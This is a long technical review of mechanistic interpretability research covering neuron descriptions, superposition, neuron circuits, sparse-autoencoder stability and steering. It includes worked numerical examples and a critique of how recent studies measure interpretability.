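Early results were discouraging. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the writing and scoring of neuron descriptions. Cammarata reports in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small one-layer model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

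The explanation of a neuron can also change with the dataset, a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021 and called an interpretability illusion. For example, a neuron that responds to both contracts and poems will look like a contract neuron if the dataset contains no poems. Testing the explanation on held-out text from the same dataset would not reveal the mistake.

Later projects improved the descriptions by generating many for each neuron and keeping the best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions that Choi and colleagues produced this way for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron, and Choi and colleagues kept the one from which a specially trained simulator best predicted the neuron's real activations. This makes a good description more likely, but a differently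 worded description with a different scope could score almost as well.

### What the Goodfire results measure

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most extensive recent case for neurons. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token.

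Their first result is that setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Different neurons are strong on different tokens, so this does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

An average can also hide concentrated damage. If the intact loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058. That could come from a slight loss of accuracy everywhere, or from one correct token in every hundred becoming about 330 times less likely while the rest were unaffected. The difference matters a great deal to someone looking for rare behaviour.

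The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert intact. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, since keeping 12% of them is then enough to hold the rise in loss within 2.9%. Both fractions are still small, but 12% is about one and a half times the original 7.8%.

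The second result is that a judge model, given a description of the neuron, detected with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the other passages were random text. This is the easiest version of the test, as the Colorado example illustrates. The test would be harder with passages on neighbouring topics or passages on which the neuron fires only moderately.

Accuracy against random text is also a poor guide to how well the description would detect the neuron's firing in ordinary use, where most neurons fire strongly on very few passages. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

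The third result uses simulation to test the description by its effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, replaced its real activations with simulated ones, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the high-activation range, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is more demanding than checking whether the simulated and real activations look alike, because it weights errors by how much they affect the model.

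The 73% is a share of the most damage the procedure could undo, not of the total damage from ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010, and the procedure could undo at most 0.008 of that, then restoring 73% would undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. A useful harder test would compare the description with a crude substitute, such as the neuron's average strong activation wherever it fires. If the substitute restored 60%, the description would be adding little. Another useful test would simulate many neurons at once, since small errors in each could compound.

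A good simulation score does not show that a neuron contributes to the network's function either. If two neurons cancel each other's effects on the output, ablating only one of them does damage, and substituting activations simulated from an accurate description would undo that damage, even though the pair adds nothing to the output.

Tigges and colleagues also had a model write text from the descriptions, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to explain if the descriptions had only picked up accidental features of the corpus. The result does not show that the descriptions are complete, because text written to match one of a neuron's roles provides no evidence about the others.

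To look for other roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which upstream neurons drove each strong activation and which downstream neurons used it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. An advantage of this method is that two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the network processes them the same way. But the number of modes depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

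### Reading the output vector

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, concentrates on what neurons contribute. One of its examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" on two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. Its automated description covers only those inputs and does not mention John.

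Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers presented on the Transformer Circuits Thread in work on concepts a model can put into words. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

This figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs. A neuron has only one down vector, so its contribution always lies along the same line, however varied its inputs are. Shone and Dunlap found that this contribution usually has one recognisable meaning at a time. A neuron could still mean one thing when it adds its vector and another when it subtracts it. The result may also depend on the lens, because an output vector could affect later processing in a way that no word captures, and a method built around words could overlook that effect or give it a misleading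 label.

When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This matters because a description of an output would be much less useful if it held for only one layer.

Third, they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores the fact. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret how the model recalls it. A neuron-by-neuron account of that recall is therefore possible, but it is long and has to include how the neurons' contributions add up.

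Researchers can also test a description by using it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their activating text, descriptions and output vectors, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. So the descriptions are accurate enough to find useful neurons, but these results don't show that they are complete.

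### Is superposition the cause of polysemantic neurons?

If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, there is little point in looking for what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common. The network could have grouped its features into neurons in many other ways that work almost as well, so the grouping carries almost no information.

Cammarata, who worked on much of the early evidence for this view, now argues that it was a misreading. He proposes instead "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function during training and then acquires related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

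The best evidence in the essay comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that many early interpretability studies used. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons hadn't changed, a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original ones were hard to interpret.

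Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. The smaller networks did not mix more unrelated things together, which they should have done if superposition were at work.

The essay also reconsiders a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the feature in superposition for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

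For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Qwen3-32B as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated because the labelling tool used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

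The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% does not measure how much cleaner networks have become, because the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. The criterion of relatedness is also quite flexible. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could fairly say that it responds to unrelated strings. Observing the order in which a neuron acquired its roles is much better evidence than a plausible story devised afterwards. Even if Cammarata is right about the cause, a researcher who wants to predict when the neuron fires still has to list the offshoots.

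Other researchers continue to assume that superposition shapes MLP neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the need for compression is much greater in the stream and because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, then even with clean neurons it would remain unclear how best to divide up the stream that they read from and write to.

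### Larger models, routing and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues got their sparsity result from a single model. inneratom-ai applied the same idea to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed on each token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold.

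| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are consistent with the claim that individual neurons have short, accurate descriptions, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they show that good descriptions would not by themselves make a model's computation easy to follow. Nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, and the trend is toward larger counts.

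A second objection is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If those tokens are mostly legal text, all of the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in legal text, even if they would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first.

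It is unclear whether this applies to the Goodfire results, because inneratom-ai has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and in that model the choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed. One could also reply that the router is part of the model, so the neurons do operate on sorted inputs. That seems right for explaining the model's behaviour, but the description should then include the router's contribution. inneratom-ai invited Goodfire's researchers to point out mistakes, but the post received no comments in its first days online.

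Weak activations are another gap in neuron descriptions. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their downstream influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activation range, and that stronger activations are easier to describe. The activations we can describe best are therefore the ones that matter most on average. But the "again" neuron had a clear role among activations that were weak by construction, and activations with a small average effect could still determine the output on particular inputs.

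testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is meant to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so researchers should test descriptions on unfamiliar text. The post suggests gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the same problem with much worse descriptions. Finding text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in a huge corpus partly addresses the problem because such text is new, but its author already had the description in mind.

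### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are good units of explanation, a small set of them should account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They compared neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

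They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the preference, kept the top-ranked ones as the circuit, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that survives. For example, suppose the intact model favours "are" by 4 units, and the model with every neuron at its average favours it by 0. A circuit that favours it by 3.8 units then has a faithfulness of 0.95. They also did the reverse, replacing the activations of the circuit's neurons with their averages and leaving the other neurons intact. If the circuit contains all the relevant neurons, almost no preference should remain.

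About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, which made the neuron circuits about as sparse and faithful as the SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. Many examined the output of an MLP layer, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together, and this required circuits about 100 times larger. Many also used integrated gradients, which estimates a component's effect by averaging its gradient over a series of intermediate activations. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which computes gradients on a version of the network with its nonlinear steps frozen at their values for the current input. They checked the resulting circuits on the original model.

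Only 200 neurons are enough here, while Gemma 3 needs up to 286,000 per token, but the two experiments measure different things. inneratom-ai set the discarded neurons to zero and required the model to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before. Arora and colleagues kept the discarded neurons at their average values and measured only the preference between two verb forms. The average activations can supply everything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore explain how the model chooses between singular and plural, but not how it produces the sentence.

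The list of neurons also omits the circuit's connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons and removed connections as well, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. On this question they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron from the capital group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

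These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for being easy to interpret, and the other 234 also had large effects. Intervening on one of the six groups, which represents the concept of a state, did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

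## Features found by sparse autoencoders

The residual stream's coordinate axes have no special status, so it needs its own units of description even if neurons are good units for MLP layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply candidate units by learning a list of directions, called a dictionary. Researchers often call an SAE's hidden units "features", but "latents" is more neutral, since it is disputed whether each one corresponds to a feature the network represents.

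### One activation vector, step by step

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the latents' activations z from an activation vector x, and a decoder, which uses z to compute an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes. There are usually many more latents than entries in x, for example 16,384 latents for the 768 entries of GPT-2's residual stream. Training minimises the average of this loss over many activation vectors:

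loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most latents to zero. Researchers fix the length of each decoder column at 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

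The table shows a small SAE with three latents and no decoder bias, applied to x = (3, 4).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Decoder direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | ReLU(−2) = 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) | ReLU(4) = 4 |

The reconstruction is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). It differs from x by (0.6, 0.8), so the squared error is 1. With λ = 2, the loss is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. An activation of 5 would reconstruct x exactly but raise the loss to 10, so the penalty makes the SAE understate the latent's strength. Latents 1 and 2 could also reconstruct x exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the loss would be 14. The lowest loss using only these two latents is 12, with activations of 2 and 3.

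### What the loss leaves out

Suppose that the first entry of x records how blue an object is, the second records how square it is, and later layers read the two entries separately. Latent 3 then stands for "blue square". The SAE uses it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, although the network never treats blue squares as a unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a larger version of this example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time, while a large one might learn all nine combinations and use one at a time.

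The loss does not depend on how later layers use the activation x. The squared error from omitting a component of x depends on the component's size, regardless of its effect on the network's output. A sparse autoencoder can therefore omit a small component that determines the output with little increase in error.

Researchers partly compensate by running the model with x̂ in place of x. Setting x to zero increases the model's loss, and they report the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. For the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, this share rose from 91.5% with 768 latents to 98.0% with 98,304. Even 98% can leave a sizeable error. If zeroing x would raise the loss from 3 to 13, the reconstruction would raise it to 3.2, an increase of almost 7%. The test also evaluates only the reconstruction as a whole, and many different dictionaries could produce nearly the same reconstruction.

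### When sparse data has only one dictionary

Under some conditions, only one dictionary fits the data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data vector is a weighted sum of at most k out of m fixed directions. They also assume the "spark condition", that every 2k of the directions are linearly independent, so two different sets of weights with at most k nonzero entries each can't give the same vector. They proved that, with enough suitably varied data, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data using at most k at a time must be the original one, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

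The proof is short for k = 1, because every data vector then lies along one of the m directions. Another dictionary of m directions that reproduces each vector with a single direction must contain a direction parallel to each of the originals. Since no two originals are parallel, these directions are all different and make up the whole dictionary.

The three decoder directions in the example satisfy the spark condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because (3, 4) is both a linear combination of the first two and a multiple of the third.

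For larger k, one version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random examples of every combination of k directions. An SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, has more than 10^180 combinations. This much data is sufficient but may not be necessary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness under different conditions, which can hold only if there are at least as many data points as features. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the dictionary is unique up to an error that depends on the noise.

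These theorems concern which dictionaries fit the data, but an SAE also has to find the right one by training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the unique optimum of a certain SAE loss only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every vector contains at most one feature.

### Do real activations meet the conditions?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that TopK SAEs come close to meeting the conditions, because their codes are sparse by construction and training reduces reconstruction error. They generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. A TopK SAE with the right number of latents and the right k recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

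Nobody knows the right number of latents or the right k for a language model, and SAEs never reconstruct the model's activations exactly. Some properties may not correspond to single directions. For example, Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They then designed an SAE to come closer to the conditions for uniqueness. It allows negative activations, discourages overlap between the directions of latents that are active together, and has a more powerful encoder.

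Nelson and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either. On synthetic data, the overlap rose from 11% for a standard TopK SAE to 99.7% for the new SAE. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the new SAE reconstructed better than the standard one, but its overlap was 38%, compared with 40% for the standard one. A simpler version, whose only change was to allow negative activations, reached 63%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to difficulties in training. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the synthetic data, are not sums of a few fixed directions.

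### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

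SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these unmatched latents had poor descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same latent.

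A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. But it is a loose standard for calling two latents the same. In the example, the directions for "square" and "blue square" have a cosine of 0.8 and would count as a match.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average can be high even when many matches are poor. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

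SAEs can reconstruct activations well without learning a reproducible dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAEs even with the smallest amounts of data. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

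Even those figures may overstate how well the latents reproduce. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

### Latents that split and merge

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe earlier work in which a latent for base64 text (a way of encoding data as characters) split in a larger SAE into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If larger dictionaries only made finer distinctions, researchers could choose a size based on how much detail they wanted.

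To test whether a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures information that a smaller one misses, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Reconstruction improves if a latent adds missing information and gets worse if it duplicates existing latents, because the SAE then adds the same information twice. They found both kinds of latent. For example, a latent for "make sure" in an SAE with 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Other latents in larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine features the smaller SAE represents separately, as a latent for "blue square" would combine "blue" and "square".

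To split merged latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

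This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it does not show that the parts are the true units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave much of a typical latent unexplained. The meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder, so its dictionary may depend on its size and random seed.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents recur across SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that latent's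 decoder direction.

On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The mean is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder weights to match.

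The stable latents carried most of the information that the model uses for prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. These results are averages, so some unstable latents could still matter a great deal on rare inputs.

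The descriptions of the two groups also differed. Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

More training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more, as these results from the same layer show:

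| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

### The same plane with different directions

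Although individual unstable latents rarely reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace they span does. This can happen if, for example, part of the activation always lies in one plane and is spread evenly in all directions within it. One SAE might learn three directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which span the same plane.

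Both SAEs can exactly reconstruct a vector of length 1 at 30 degrees. The first adds 1.155 times its 0-degree direction to 0.577 times its 120-degree direction, and the second uses the same coefficients for its 60-degree and 300-degree directions. Both use two latents with the same total activation, so their losses are equal. Because the cloud is round, their average losses are also equal, and only the seed determines which set of directions an SAE learns.

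The closest pair of directions, one from each dictionary, is 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), so no latent in one dictionary matches any latent in the other. But both dictionaries span the same plane, and an SAE with no latents in that plane would reconstruct the data badly. The data therefore determine the plane but not the directions within it. If each data point instead lay on one of three separate lines in the plane, the data would also determine the directions.

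Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. Those 20 also had definite directions, which the SAEs failed to find, so an unstable latent is not evidence that the network lacks definite features in that region.

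In GPT-2, the recurring subspace has far more than two dimensions. The unstable latents had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they mainly occupy, of about 59–65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length on average, so some overlap between seeds is expected by chance. Better evidence that the subspace recurs is that a simple classifier, trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises from this kind of ambiguity.

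### Making dictionaries agree

Restricting what an SAE can learn is one way to get more consistent dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1. A single latent with no bias can reconstruct a vector along its own decoder direction only if this product is 1, as it is for all three latents in the example. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a product near zero, and these tend to be hard to interpret.

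The constraint made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. It also improved reconstruction and almost eliminated "dead" latents, which never activate. These made up about 20% of some standard SAEs. The constraint therefore seems to remove bad solutions, not just force the dictionaries to agree. So far, Brzozowski and Chung have trained SAEs with this constraint on only two small language models.

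Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many sparse autoencoders (SAEs), removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But the training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run can help with reconstruction.

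Agreement between runs can also come from the experimental set-up. Archetypal SAEs build each direction from cluster centres in the data, and their developers reported greater stability than with ordinary SAEs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that all the runs had started from identical dictionaries. When they started the runs from different dictionaries, the average distance between archetypal dictionaries fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary TopK dictionaries reached 0.17. They recommend tracking the distance throughout training, since only runs that start apart can show convergence.

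Even if SAEs really converge on the same dictionary, this shows only that the data and the loss together favour one answer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, normally gives the same directions every time, yet few researchers would conclude that a network computes with its principal components. Similarly, if colours and shapes always have the same strength, SAEs with nine latents and one active at a time (k = 1) could all converge on one dictionary of the nine colour-shape combinations, even though the network represents three colours and three shapes.

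Checking whether a latent reappears when the seed changes therefore tests the claim that the data and the method determine it. Researchers cannot make that claim about a latent that disappears. One that reappears is not an accident of initialisation, but it may still reflect a bias that all the runs share. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had far fewer stable latents, so stability depends on something the network has learned, but this does not show that the latents are the network's own units.

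### Evidence from steering

Steering tests whether a latent's direction affects the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the decoder direction v to the residual stream h, giving h + α·v, and observes the output. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks on a latent:

- Necessity: ablating the latent removes the concept from the model's responses.
- Sufficiency: activating only this latent produces the corresponding behaviour.
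- Specificity: the effect matches the concept and does not include others.

Steering mainly tests the last two. If adding a "French" direction makes the model write in French, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the text it was based on. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes this point in favour of steering, but also describes steering as controlled damage to the model.

Successful steering does not show that the latent is a unit in the network. In the example, adding 5 times the "blue square" direction makes the same change, (3, 4), as adding 3 times "blue" and 4 times "square", so the model would respond identically whichever description is right. Steering with a large α can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, so it does not establish that the model relies on the direction when processing ordinary text.

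A strong steering effect may also come partly from directions similar to the latent being steered. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that steering is never perfectly targeted, and finds that latents with many similar directions around them need a smaller steering strength α to push a model past a refusal threshold.

Steering a latent can have no effect even when the latent corresponds to a real feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched latents to known features in a small synthetic model, ignoring sign. One latent pointed in the opposite direction from its feature, and steering it in the supposedly positive direction had a measured effect of exactly zero because a ReLU clipped the output.

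Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, recommend steering at several strengths, steering groups of latents as well as single ones, and using random directions as a control. They studied latents that were most active on text in which an AI says it is not a person. Steering these latents switched the output to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and to a collective "we" in a Gemma model. The latents' label described when they were active, but not how they affected the output. The paper also reports three latents that the model could do without one at a time. Suppressing all three at once reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, an effect that testing them individually would have missed.

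## Finding a circuit and testing it by intervention

Most circuit studies of language models examine components larger than single neurons. Researchers try to find which attention heads and MLP layers, and which connections between them, are responsible for one narrow behaviour. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

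### The indirect-object task

The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference by the logit difference, the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John" before converting scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

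A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry it out, mainly in three steps:

- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route.
- At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads read this record and make later heads attend less to "John".
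- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

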